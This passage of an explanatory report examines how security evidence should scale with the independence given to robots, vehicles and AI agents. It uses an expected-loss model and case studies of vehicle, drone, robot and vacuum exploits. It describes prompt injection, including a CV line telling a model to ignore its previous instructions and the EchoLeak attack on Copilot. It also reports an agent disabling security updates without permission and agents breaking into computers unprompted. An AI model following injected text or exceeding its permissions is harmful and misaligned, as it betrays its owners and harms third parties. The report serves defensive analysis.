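# How security assurance is linked to the independence permitted to autonomous systems

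## What do autonomy, security and assurance mean, and how are they connected?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that pursues a goal with little or no human direction. Driverless cars, delivery robots and inspection drones are physical examples. AI agents are autonomous programs built around a language model (an AI system trained on text). They can read email, run code or pay invoices through the tools their owners connect to them. Autonomous systems save labour because nobody has to attend to every step. This also makes them attractive targets, because an attacker who takes control of one can do whatever its owner lets it do, possibly with nobody watching. Anyone who licenses, buys or runs such a system therefore has to decide how much evidence of security to demand before letting it act alone, and whether more independence should require more evidence.

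In *Assured Autonomy Survey*, Rouff and Watkins (2022) report no clear agreement on when a system counts as autonomous, but they distinguish autonomy from automation. An automated process follows a fixed series of steps, while an autonomous system directs itself. A washing machine finishes its cycle unattended, for example, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous. For security purposes, it is more useful to ask how autonomous a system is than whether it is autonomous. Autonomy, or independence, is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving each one.

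### Capability, authority, autonomy and access

Capability is what a system can do, given its hardware, software and training. Authority is what someone has permitted it to do. Autonomy concerns whether it has to ask before acting. Access is what it can technically reach, such as files, accounts, keys, motors and doors.

Being able to do something is different from having the authority to do it. A junior accountant may be able to release a payment and still need a manager's signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, base the rules for AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil on this parallel. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling on its independence. Then they decide how much independence to allow, based on the possible damage, whether people could undo it, and who would answer for it. A command to a chemical process,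 unlike a change to a code repository, cannot be rolled back. A less capable agent with a narrow scope may therefore get more freedom than a highly capable one. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that a machine's ability to run unattended in a warehouse does not justify giving it the same independence in a care home. Engineers use the term operating domain for the places, conditions and tasks for which someone has approved a system's independent operation.

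Authority and autonomy are harder to tell apart, since "letting the robot do it" can mean either. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats them as separate settings. An agent may have permission to take part in an action but still need a human's approval before it goes ahead. Removing the approval step increases the agent's autonomy but not its authority. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) compare two agents. One can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. The other can use many tools but stops to ask its user what to do next. The calculator agent has more autonomy but less authority, and it could hardly hurt anyone. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that it does not follow from the agent's capability. Yet most evaluations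 of autonomy still rely on tests of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks.

Access is the term that matters most when a system is attacked. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a founding text of computer security, defines authorising someone as granting them access, so authority and access should match. In practice they come to differ. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance on AI agents issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that has access to everybody's meetings but needs only those of the user who asked. The bot's owner could instruct it to ignore other people's meetings. That would narrow its authority but not its access, and an attacker who controlled the bot would have no reason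 to follow the instruction.

### Safety and security

In engineering, safety concerns accidental harm and security concerns deliberate attack. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an example to show why safety and security need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum from the message he receives, and if noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But an adversary on the line can change the message, compute the correct checksum for the altered version and send both, so Bob's check passes. The checksum works as designed but doesn't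 protect the message from her. To stop her, Alice needs to send a number that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob, so that the adversary cannot compute it.

An attacker also changes how likely a failure is. Suppose a robot's camera software misreads one visual pattern in a million. The robot would rarely meet that pattern by chance, but someone who has found it and can print it on a sticker can make the robot fail whenever they like. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes the security engineer's task as programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Guidance from the University of York considers a vehicle whose planning software receives falsified data. An attacker could drive it into obstacles that its sensors had detected, or trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. The brake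 is a safety device, but it stops protecting people if an attacker can choose when to apply it. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that considering security leaves the list of hazards unchanged but alters the judgement of how likely each one is to end in an accident.

Faults can be systematic as well as random. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey, attributes random failures to causes such as material wear or electromagnetic interference, and systematic ones to developers' mistakes. A systematic fault is in the design, so it recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. An attack differs from an ordinary fault because someone deliberately arranges those conditions. Safety engineers can often specify a tolerable range of uncertainty and design for the worst case within it, as *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) explains, whereas a defender against attack has to reason about the opponent's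 aims, incentives and abilities. A competent opponent will look for conditions outside the range the engineers designed for.

A system can be safe without being secure, or secure without being safe. Lin and colleagues mention a driverless car that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical AI that protects its data well but gives biased advice. Safety features can also weaken security. Remote diagnostic ports, emergency maintenance passwords and over-the-air updates help keep a machine in good order, but *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security", lists them as additions to the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can feed something into a system or take something out.

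Two kinds of bad event follow from this. In a compromise, an outsider gains control of a system or of the inputs that steer it. An unsanctioned action is one that the system had no permission to take and that no outsider caused. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and switches off security updates because they require restarts. If nobody had permitted that, it would be an unsanctioned action, and protection against intruders would not have prevented it.

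### How independence makes a compromise worse

*Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that cybersecurity risks rise with autonomy. That sounds right, but the claim covers several mechanisms that do not all depend equally on independence.

Autonomy affects security most directly by removing the person who could refuse a harmful request. When a system must ask before each act, an attacker who controls it still has to get a person to approve the request. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgement. Rouff and Watkins warn that an autonomous system may have no human in the loop who could stop the harm. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (2023) claims that independence leaves no possibility of human intervention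 when a system misbehaves, which is too strong for a robot with a stop button or a remote operator. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a human to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions those are.

A person with a stop button also needs time to press it. If a supervisor takes twenty seconds to notice a problem and react, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second will have travelled 30 metres, and a software agent sending ten payments a second will have sent two hundred. The joint guidance warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, and *ARC* warns that robots with high levels of autonomy can do harm at scale before anyone can intervene. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's National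 Cyber Security Centre considers an agent not ready for use if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

An agent that plans its own work also has to gather its own information, so it reads web pages, emails and documents written by strangers. An attacker can plant text in any of these, and if the agent is built on a language model, the model may follow that text as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may follow it.

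Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with queries that keep commands and data separate, so the database can't treat a customer's name as a command. David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for today's language models, because they don't internally distinguish instructions from data and only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. Filters and training make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy", which means a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. At worst, an injection lets the attacker do anything the agent's tools allow.

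This mechanism may not be unique to autonomy, since a closely supervised agent may read just as many emails from strangers. But a more independent agent can act on what it reads without a person first checking for problems, such as a CV that contains instructions to the agent.

How much an attacker gains depends on the agent's authority and access. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical company that has an agent approve purchases and, for convenience, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews those permissions after launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that no one considered risky, gains all the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. These actions are detected late because the records show them as a trusted agent's usual work. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means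 giving a system only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Least privilege would not keep the attacker out of the tool, but it would limit what he could do from there.

Finally, one flaw can repeat across a fleet. Anderson and Needham describe a pay-television system in which attackers obtained a cryptographic key, possibly by probing the chip of a single smartcard. The system did not protect the cards' serial numbers, so the attackers could use that key to reactivate other cards that the broadcaster had switched off. If robots share software, or worse, keys, an attacker who breaks into one can likewise reuse that work on the others. The problem comes from copying, so a fleet of remotely driven robots would have it too. But independence makes it affordable to run a thousand robots with a handful of staff, who could not stop them all at once.

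### A simple model of expected loss

Most of this fits into one line of arithmetic:

**expected loss = chance of compromise × chance that nobody stops the act × harm the authority allows**

The chance of compromise is for a fixed period, such as a year, and grows as the system takes in more untrusted input. The chance that nobody stops the act grows with the system's autonomy and speed. The harm depends on what the system is allowed to do and where.

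One example is a delivery robot that carries parcels along city pavements, crosses roads, and holds the entry codes of apartment buildings. Its operator can have a person approve each move, have a person supervise and stop it if necessary, or let it run unsupervised. The last row of the table shows an unsupervised robot with less authority. Its operator has deleted the entry codes, limited it to cheap parcels, and fitted controls that keep it at walking pace on the footpaths of one campus. All the figures are invented for illustration.

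| Regime | Chance of compromise in a year | Chance that nobody stops the act | Harm the authority allows | Expected loss per year | Highest chance of compromise that keeps the loss to £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each move approved, broad authority | 2% | 5% | £50,000 | £50 | 4% |
| Supervised, broad authority | 3% | 40% | £50,000 | £600 | 0.5% |
| Unsupervised, broad authority | 4% | 90% | £50,000 | £1,800 | 0.22% |
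| Unsupervised, narrow authority | 4% | 90% | £1,000 | £36 | 11% |

For the unsupervised robot with broad authority, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.9 × £50,000 = £1,800, which is 36 times the expected loss when a human approves each move. The higher chance of compromise accounts for a factor of 2, and the lack of human approval for a factor of 18.

Cutting the robot's authority more than reverses this. If the harm falls to £1,000, the unsupervised robot's expected loss is £36, compared with £50 for the robot that must ask before every move. The two losses are equal when the harm is about £1,390. The operator could also reach £50 through security alone, by reducing the chance of compromise from 4% to about 0.11%, but would then have to show that the chance really was that low.

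The last column shows the highest acceptable chance of compromise if the operator can tolerate a loss of £100 a year, calculated by dividing £100 by the other two factors in the formula. For the broad robot, this limit falls from 4% with approval to 0.22% without supervision, so each step towards independence requires stronger evidence of security. *ARC* argues that the evidence behind a permission should always increase with the level of autonomy. On this model, that holds only while authority stays fixed, because the narrow robot is as independent as any in the table but needs the least security of the four.

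The offset works only if the limits restrict what the system can actually do. An operator who leaves the entry codes in the robot's memory but instructs it not to use them has reduced its authority without reducing its access. A thief who takes over the robot still has the codes, so the harm is still £50,000. When access exceeds authority, the third factor has to be based on access. Confinement means technical limits on the harm a compromised system can do, such as a geographic boundary or a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer).

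The model treats the three factors as separate, but an attacker can connect them. A robot that can open apartment buildings is worth more effort to attack than one that carries sandwiches across a campus, so greater authority probably raises the chance of compromise as well as the harm. An attacker can also wait until the supervisor is away, so the average chance of being stopped is a poor guide. The chance of compromise can't simply be looked up, either. *Schneider on Security* contrasts attacks with component failures, whose natural causes occur at rates beyond human control, and observes that no authoritative data exist on successful attacks and their impact, partly because some victims are unable to disclose them.

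Expected loss also doesn't show whether a fleet's losses come steadily or all at once. A thousand of the narrow robots have an expected loss of £36,000 a year, whether or not they share a flaw. If they share none and attackers have to break into them one at a time, the operator can expect around 36 harmful incidents in a typical year and could budget for them. If all thousand share one flaw, nothing happens in 96 years out of 100, but in each of the other four about 900 robots do damage together, at a cost of £900,000. Even that figure may be too low, since 900 robots stopped across a campus's paths at the same moment could block an ambulance, which one robot could not.

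Money is a crude measure of harm, especially where people may get hurt. The formula also omits unsanctioned actions, the benefits of independence, and cases where removing a person from the process gives attackers one less way in.

### Assurance

Security assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will resist or withstand deliberate attack. Rouff and Watkins note that software engineers tend to use "assurance" to mean that a program operates correctly, while security specialists use it to mean that a system keeps its information confidential, intact and available. A delivery robot needs both, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Thousands of uneventful deliveries are good evidence of how the robot copes with kerbs and rain, but weak evidence of how it would behave in the hands of an attacker who had studied it.

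Evidence also becomes outdated as attackers learn and owners change the software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend graduated autonomy, which means increasing a system's independence in steps as evidence accumulates and reducing it when evidence weakens.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system or its maker meets set requirements. Buyers and regulators can use it as evidence that those requirements are met, but it does not cover anything the requirements omit.

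An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the established form, the safety case, which is already required for military systems and in the offshore oil, rail and nuclear industries.

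## How have attacks on vehicles, drones and robots been analysed, and what did they show?

Engineers analyse attacks on machines during design, to anticipate what an attacker might do, and after an attack or demonstration, to learn why the defences failed. For design, car makers mostly use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) together with attack trees. STPA-Sec is a newer alternative from accident prevention, and CAST applies the same theory to past incidents. The methods miss different things, including some of the cases below.

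### Threat analysis and attack trees

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is normally the main activity in early security analysis, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020). ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, sets out the steps. Suppose a company applies them to the delivery robot that holds entry codes for apartment buildings. Its engineers list what needs protecting, such as the codes and motor commands. They identify the harm that would follow if someone stole or altered each item, and rate that harm for safety, money, operation and privacy. Next they describe the threats that could cause it and trace the paths an attacker could take. They rate how feasible each path is by the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity it requires. They combine the harm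 and feasibility ratings into a risk rating, and the company then decides whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it with, for example, an insurer, or accept it.

*SaSeVAL* (2021), which presents a method for validating safety-critical systems, describes a cross-check between TARA and the hazard analysis that safety engineers carry out for accidental failures. Hazard analysis for cars rates controllability, meaning how easily the driver could avoid harm once something has gone wrong. EVITA, a European framework for TARA, rates attacks for controllability too. A car with no driver gets the worst controllability rating, so an attack on its brakes is given a higher risk rating than the same attack on a car with a driver, even though it is no easier to carry out.

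*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) applies EVITA and another framework, HEAVENS, to one function, the handling of road speed limits, and uses attack trees in both to find the attacker's paths. The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, and the leaves are ways of achieving it. The attacker needs only one of the branches that meet at an OR node, but all of those that meet at an AND node. If analysts assign a cost to every leaf, they can find the cost of the cheapest attack by adding the costs at AND nodes and taking the cheapest branch at OR nodes.

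The table shows a small tree for the delivery robot, with made-up costs. The goal is to open an apartment building. Each robot holds the code for one building, and all the robots obey commands that carry the same secret key.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Cost for one building | Cost for 100 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | A caretaker who sells the code (£2,000) | £2,000 | £200,000 |
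| Theft | A stolen robot (£200) and the means to read its memory (£3,000) | £3,200 | £320,000 |
| Impersonating the operator | The shared key (£6,000, paid once) and a spot within radio range (£50 each time) | £6,050 | £11,000 |

Bribery is the cheapest attack on a single building, so spending money to protect the key would not make the attacker's job any harder. From the fourth building on, the key is cheaper than bribery because the attacker pays for it only once, and for a hundred buildings it is by far the cheapest option. An analyst who draws the tree for one robot would therefore rank the shared key last, even though it is the worst problem for the fleet.

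An attack tree also contains only the attacks its creators thought of. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) addresses this with software that drafts attack trees, including some for parts of cars, a drone and a ship. Experts graded the trees partly on novelty, and a tree needed more than three unexpected attack methods to get the top mark. They also graded whether the attack paths made sense, because a long list of far-fetched attacks is not useful.

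### STPA-Sec and CAST

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed starting from losses instead of threats. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends STPA, an existing technique for finding hazards. STPA's premise, set out in Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, is that unsafe interactions between parts can cause accidents even when no part has failed.

For the delivery robot, unacceptable losses might be an injured pedestrian or a stranger inside a building. The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The dispatcher's software sends the robot its route and releases door codes, the robot's planner commands the motors, and sensors report back. For each command, the analysts ask whether a loss could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong moment, or stopping it too soon or too late. For example, releasing a door code is unsafe when the robot isn't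 at the door. Then they work out how that could happen, by accident or on purpose. An attacker could falsify the robot's position, so that the robot reports its arrival and the dispatcher's software releases the code. An attack tree about stolen codes could easily omit this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to steal a key or guess a password.

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* similarly criticises methods that examine each component of a system alone, because they overlook how components affect each other. But it also finds STPA-Sec weak on security problems that don't threaten safety. STPA-Sec also gives less help with imagining what an attacker would try. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) reports a comparison on autonomous vehicles in which STPA-Sec did better on social and organisational causes,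 while a rival method, CHASSIS, focused more on attackers' activities.

Investigators using CAST (causal analysis based on the same accident theory) reconstruct an incident and draw the controls that existed at the time, from the technicians up to the board and the regulator. At each level they ask what people knew and why their decisions seemed reasonable, and then recommend changes to the controls. *Cyber Safety* (Salim and Madnick) adapted CAST to a cyber-attack on the retailer TJX. *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident* (Kabanov and Madnick, 2021) used it on the theft of data about 148 million people from the credit agency Equifax, and found 19 systemic failures across four levels of control. CAST can explain why so many people had left the intruder's route open, whereas an attack tree would only have traced the route. But CAST needs an incident and a good deal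 of inside information. The robot cases below come largely from outsiders, who could see a flaw and the maker's replies but not the decisions behind them.

### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it. They entered through Uconnect, its touchscreen entertainment system. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, noted that some Uconnect systems had services listening on the Sprint mobile network, where an outsider could reach them. From Uconnect the pair reached the transmission and brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. They could also change its speed and work the wipers. Cars of this kind connect their parts through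 a shared network called a CAN bus. Hamad and colleagues point out that it has no authentication, so a part that receives a command can't check who sent it.

Fiat Chrysler, the maker, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) described this as the first formal vehicle safety campaign over a cybersecurity threat. The company insisted it had found no defect and was acting out of caution. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, listed only the researchers' demonstration in its file, with no complaints, crashes or injuries.

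On 23 July the company blocked remote access inside the mobile network, which required nothing from owners, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*. Repairing the cars took much longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had repaired 75% of them by late April 2016, eight months after it began notifying owners, and 98.6% by July 2017, which left about 19,000 unrepaired. Miller asked on Twitter whether it was cheaper to design secure cars or to do recalls.

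The Jeep had a driver, so independence did little to make this attack possible. The driver's presence didn't prevent it, because the attackers could override some of his controls. A driverless Jeep would have been worse off mainly because nobody aboard could have steered for the verge or warned other traffic. Prior certification would not have required the missing defences, because US car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and none of those standards covered cybersecurity in 2015.

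### Drones and false satellite signals

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, and in 2012 civilian GPS signals carried no proof that they came from a satellite. In June of that year, at White Sands, New Mexico, Todd Humphreys and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin targeted a small helicopter drone hovering on autopilot. From about 620 metres away, they transmitted imitation GPS signals strong enough for the receiver to follow instead of the real ones, then altered them so that the drone appeared to be climbing. The autopilot corrected by descending, and a safety pilot took manual control before the drone hit the ground.

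The attackers entered through the drone's navigation receiver without breaking into its computer. They could move the drone indirectly by feeding it a false position, but they couldn't read its files or give it a new mission. In this case, independence made things worse because the autopilot turned the false position into movement, while a person watching the drone could see that it was falling. STPA-Sec suits this case well because every part did its job. The receiver tracked the strongest signal, and the autopilot held its altitude according to a false reading.

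No US rule required a drone's navigation to resist false signals, so certification offered no protection. Humphreys asked Congress the following month to require this resistance for drones heavier than 18 pounds. Hamad and colleagues describe the same weakness in the sensors that cars use to avoid collisions, where false signals can create imaginary obstacles or hide real ones. Encrypting the car's data does not help, they note, because the attacker interferes with the physical signal before it becomes data, so the car has to check the signal itself.

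Humphreys's test drew attention partly because the United States had lost an RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, over Iran six months earlier, in December 2011. Iranian television showed the drone apparently almost undamaged, and Iran claimed to have brought it down electronically. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's control link, which put it on autopilot, and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran. US officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published evidence that would settle the matter.

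If the Iranian account is right, the attackers used a safety feature against the drone. Flying on alone after losing contact is sensible if the radio has failed, but here it would have removed the only people who could have noticed that the drone was off course. The account is open to doubt, though, because military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which are much harder to imitate. The 2012 test doesn't resolve this doubt because it used a small civilian drone at close range. Public records don't show what security certification the RQ-170 had.

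### Humanoids and robot dogs

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes comparatively cheap humanoid and four-legged robots. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a way to take over several of its models from within Bluetooth range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The attack used the Bluetooth link through which owners connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. The link was encrypted, but every robot used the same built-in keys, and the setup program ran commands that an attacker had inserted into the Wi-Fi details.

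The attacker gained complete control of the robot's computer. A compromised robot could also take control of others nearby, so the researchers warned that an attack could spread through a fleet without further human effort. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, notes that the affected humanoids and robot dogs share firmware, the software built into a device.

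A company can use encryption in many places and still leave hard-coded secrets in its products. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, judged the security design of Unitree's G1 humanoid to be the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, but they found hard-coded secrets in it. A comparison table in their paper wrongly lists the robot as having none. They also ran an AI hacking agent on a G1 to see what an attacker could reach from it. The agent mapped routes towards Unitree's cloud servers but failed to log in anonymously, and the researchers chose not to try the robot's own credentials.

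Unitree also handled the report poorly. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May, and by July it had stopped answering. After publication, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that police in Nottinghamshire were testing an affected robot dog and had ignored his attempts to warn them. CAST would look closely at the unanswered emails, which an attack tree for the robot would leave out.

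A year later Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more routes into the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the more serious one began with Bluetooth and relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud. Each robot now had a key that only the cloud could unlock, but the cloud unlocked it for anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned the robot. After further steps the attacker had full control and could use one G1 to attack another. Laflamme tested this on two robots in the same room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse. He also pointed out that an attacker could switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds.

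This time Unitree cooperated and paid Laflamme $5,000. It added the ownership check to its cloud in about two months. The flaws inside the robot were harder to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any released firmware fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

Neither takeover depended on how independently the robots were acting. A G1 under remote control would have been just as easy to take over, and its operator might have been unable to stop it, because an attacker with full control of the robot's computer also controls the software that handles stop commands. Independence would matter after the takeover, for instance if nobody was near enough to cut the power.

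The 2025 flaws look like ones that a basic security standard should prevent. In *Cybersecurity in Autonomous Machine Systems Development*, Pentikäinen, Malm and Heikkilä list the 13 provisions that the European standards body ETSI published for consumer devices in 2019. These include storing credentials securely, checking input, keeping the attack surface small and handling reports of flaws. Unitree's robots fell short on all four. Pentikäinen and colleagues thought that such requirements should already apply to autonomous systems. A certificate based on them would have required the missing defences, at least formally.

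### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

Owners of DJI's Romo robot vacuum had such certificates. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that identified him as its owner. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the servers accepted the token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, so he could see live video, turn on microphones and view maps of strangers' homes. He did this without breaking any encryption, because DJI's servers checked that he was a customer but not which robot was his.

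DJI's account in *Security and Continuous Improvement* differs slightly. The company says it discovered the flaw during a routine review in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. It says it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and that it deployed fixes to its systems on 8 and 10 February without owners having to do anything. DJI also promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his reports, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). TechSpot reported that Azdoufal then found more weaknesses, including one so severe that The Verge, which broke the story, withheld the details.

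According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, the Romo earned three security certificates in 2025, before the flaw came to light. One was for ETSI's consumer standard, another confirmed compliance with the EU's cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment, and the third was the top grade of a rating scheme that includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. ETSI's provisions call for the protection of personal data, so a strict reading could already rule out this flaw, but the assessments did not stop it from reaching customers. sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. It considers DJI's audits legitimate within their stated scope, but objects to the company presenting limited tests as proof that its products are secure. For example, a vacuum cleaner can pass its tests even if the server that controls thousands of them has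 a flaw.

The vacuum's independence had an indirect effect. Azdoufal didn't touch the software that plans the cleaning route, but a vacuum that navigates by itself needs cameras and a map, which an ordinary vacuum cleaner doesn't have, and it works unwatched much of the time. Analysts using plain STPA-Sec could have missed the problem, since the main loss was privacy and nobody was in physical danger. Analysts using TARA would have been more likely to find it, because privacy is a separate category of harm in that method, provided that they included the cloud in their analysis.

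The cases also suggest that repair time depends heavily on where the flaw is. Fiat Chrysler blocked access through the mobile network within days of the demonstration, but took two years to repair nearly all the cars. DJI fixed its servers within weeks, and Unitree added an ownership check to its cloud while a fix for the robots was still unconfirmed. A maker that can correct a fault centrally can protect a whole fleet quickly, but a flaw in a central service can also affect many users at once, as when a single missing check exposed 7,000 homes.

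### Did ordinary weaknesses matter more than autonomy?

One reading of these cases is that the attacks relied on ordinary weaknesses, such as exposed interfaces and shared keys, and had little to do with the software that lets the machines act independently. The table sorts the cases by whether they fit this reading. It includes a talk by Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, whose abstract appeared in the programme of the German hackers' association CCC. They took over Unitree robots through several ordinary flaws, and also by prompt injection against the robot's built-in AI agent.

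| Case | How the attacker got in | Part played by autonomy software | Demonstration or attack in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-170, 2011 | Disputed | Autopilot, on Iran's account | Attack in use, if it happened |
| Helicopter drone, 2012 | Satellite signals without authentication | Autopilot acted on a false position | Demonstration |
| Jeep, 2015 | Services exposed on the mobile network | None | Demonstration |
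| Unitree robots, 2025 | Shared keys and unchecked input | None | Demonstration |
| Unitree robots, Qu, Xu and Xiao | Ordinary flaws, and prompt injection | The AI agent was one way in | Demonstration |
| Unitree G1, 2026 | Missing ownership check, then flaws in the Bluetooth software | None on the Bluetooth route | Demonstration |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Missing ownership check | None | Accidental discovery |

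The hypothesis explains well how attackers get in. Autonomy software played no part in four of the six undisputed cases, and in a fifth the researchers also had ordinary routes available. Even Laflamme's other route, through the G1's chatbot, exploited careless handling of an uploaded file rather than any decision by the AI. Prompt injection is a real exception, because the attacker misleads the AI itself. But in Qu, Xu and Xiao's work it gave full control of the computer, which required someone to have left a path from the chatbot to the robot's highest privileges, a conventional failure of least privilege.

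The 2012 drone attack is clearer evidence against the hypothesis. One could also call unauthenticated signals an ordinary weakness, but the attack worked only because software was flying the aircraft. Armies have since come to use false satellite signals routinely, most visibly in the war in Ukraine, so this demonstration also has the clearest counterpart in later real attacks.

Most of the table's evidence comes from researchers, who choose targets partly for convenience. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Researchers also have little reason to attempt a difficult attack when an easy one works. While every robot in a fleet has the same key, for example, nobody needs to study how to fool the robots' planner. The evidence therefore shows which weaknesses were easiest to exploit, but it can't show how the autonomy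 software would hold up once makers had fixed them.

Real-world attacks also point to ordinary weaknesses, though few are on record for robots. In 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse at the owners through the speakers, Australia's ABC reported. The company blamed reused passwords. An established way to steal a keyless car, which unlocks when its fob is near, is to use radio equipment to relay the fob's signal from further away. This works on cars with no autonomy. Hamad and colleagues note that thieves do not need to break the encryption, and that researchers had revealed the weakness more than a decade earlier.

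Expected loss also depends on the harm that follows a break-in, and autonomy can add to that harm even when the break-in is ordinary, as with the Romo's cameras or a humanoid whose collision detection is only software. So a regulator who wanted security evidence before allowing a robot to work alone could reasonably begin with basic questions that apply to any connected device, such as whether each robot has its own key and whether the server checks who owns the robot. The answers would be easy to obtain and would have exposed the 2025 Unitree flaw and the Romo's. They would not have exposed the helicopter drone's weakness, because finding it would have required its operators to test how the autopilot responded to false instrument readings.

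## What have compromises of AI agents shown?

Outsiders started every attack on a vehicle or robot described so far. They attack AI agents too, but in 2026 several agents also broke or tried to break into other people's computers with no outsider directing them.

The two kinds of event require different evidence. To learn whether an outsider could hijack an agent, its owner can hire testers to feed it hostile text and try to steal its credentials. An agent that passes those tests could still get stuck on a task and do something its owner never allowed. To check for that, testers have to give it hard or impossible tasks, without attacking it, and watch what it does.

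### Agents that outsiders hijacked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract this material by sending an employee an email. The email contained instructions for the model, and the employee didn't have to open it. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files and follow the instructions. Copilot had no permission to send anything outside the company, but it could write an answer that made her browser do so. Aim had reported the flaw in January. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May and said it had affected no customers.

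Copilot had little autonomy, since it acted only when someone asked it a question. The flaw was serious because Copilot could read so much and processed a stranger's email together with confidential files.

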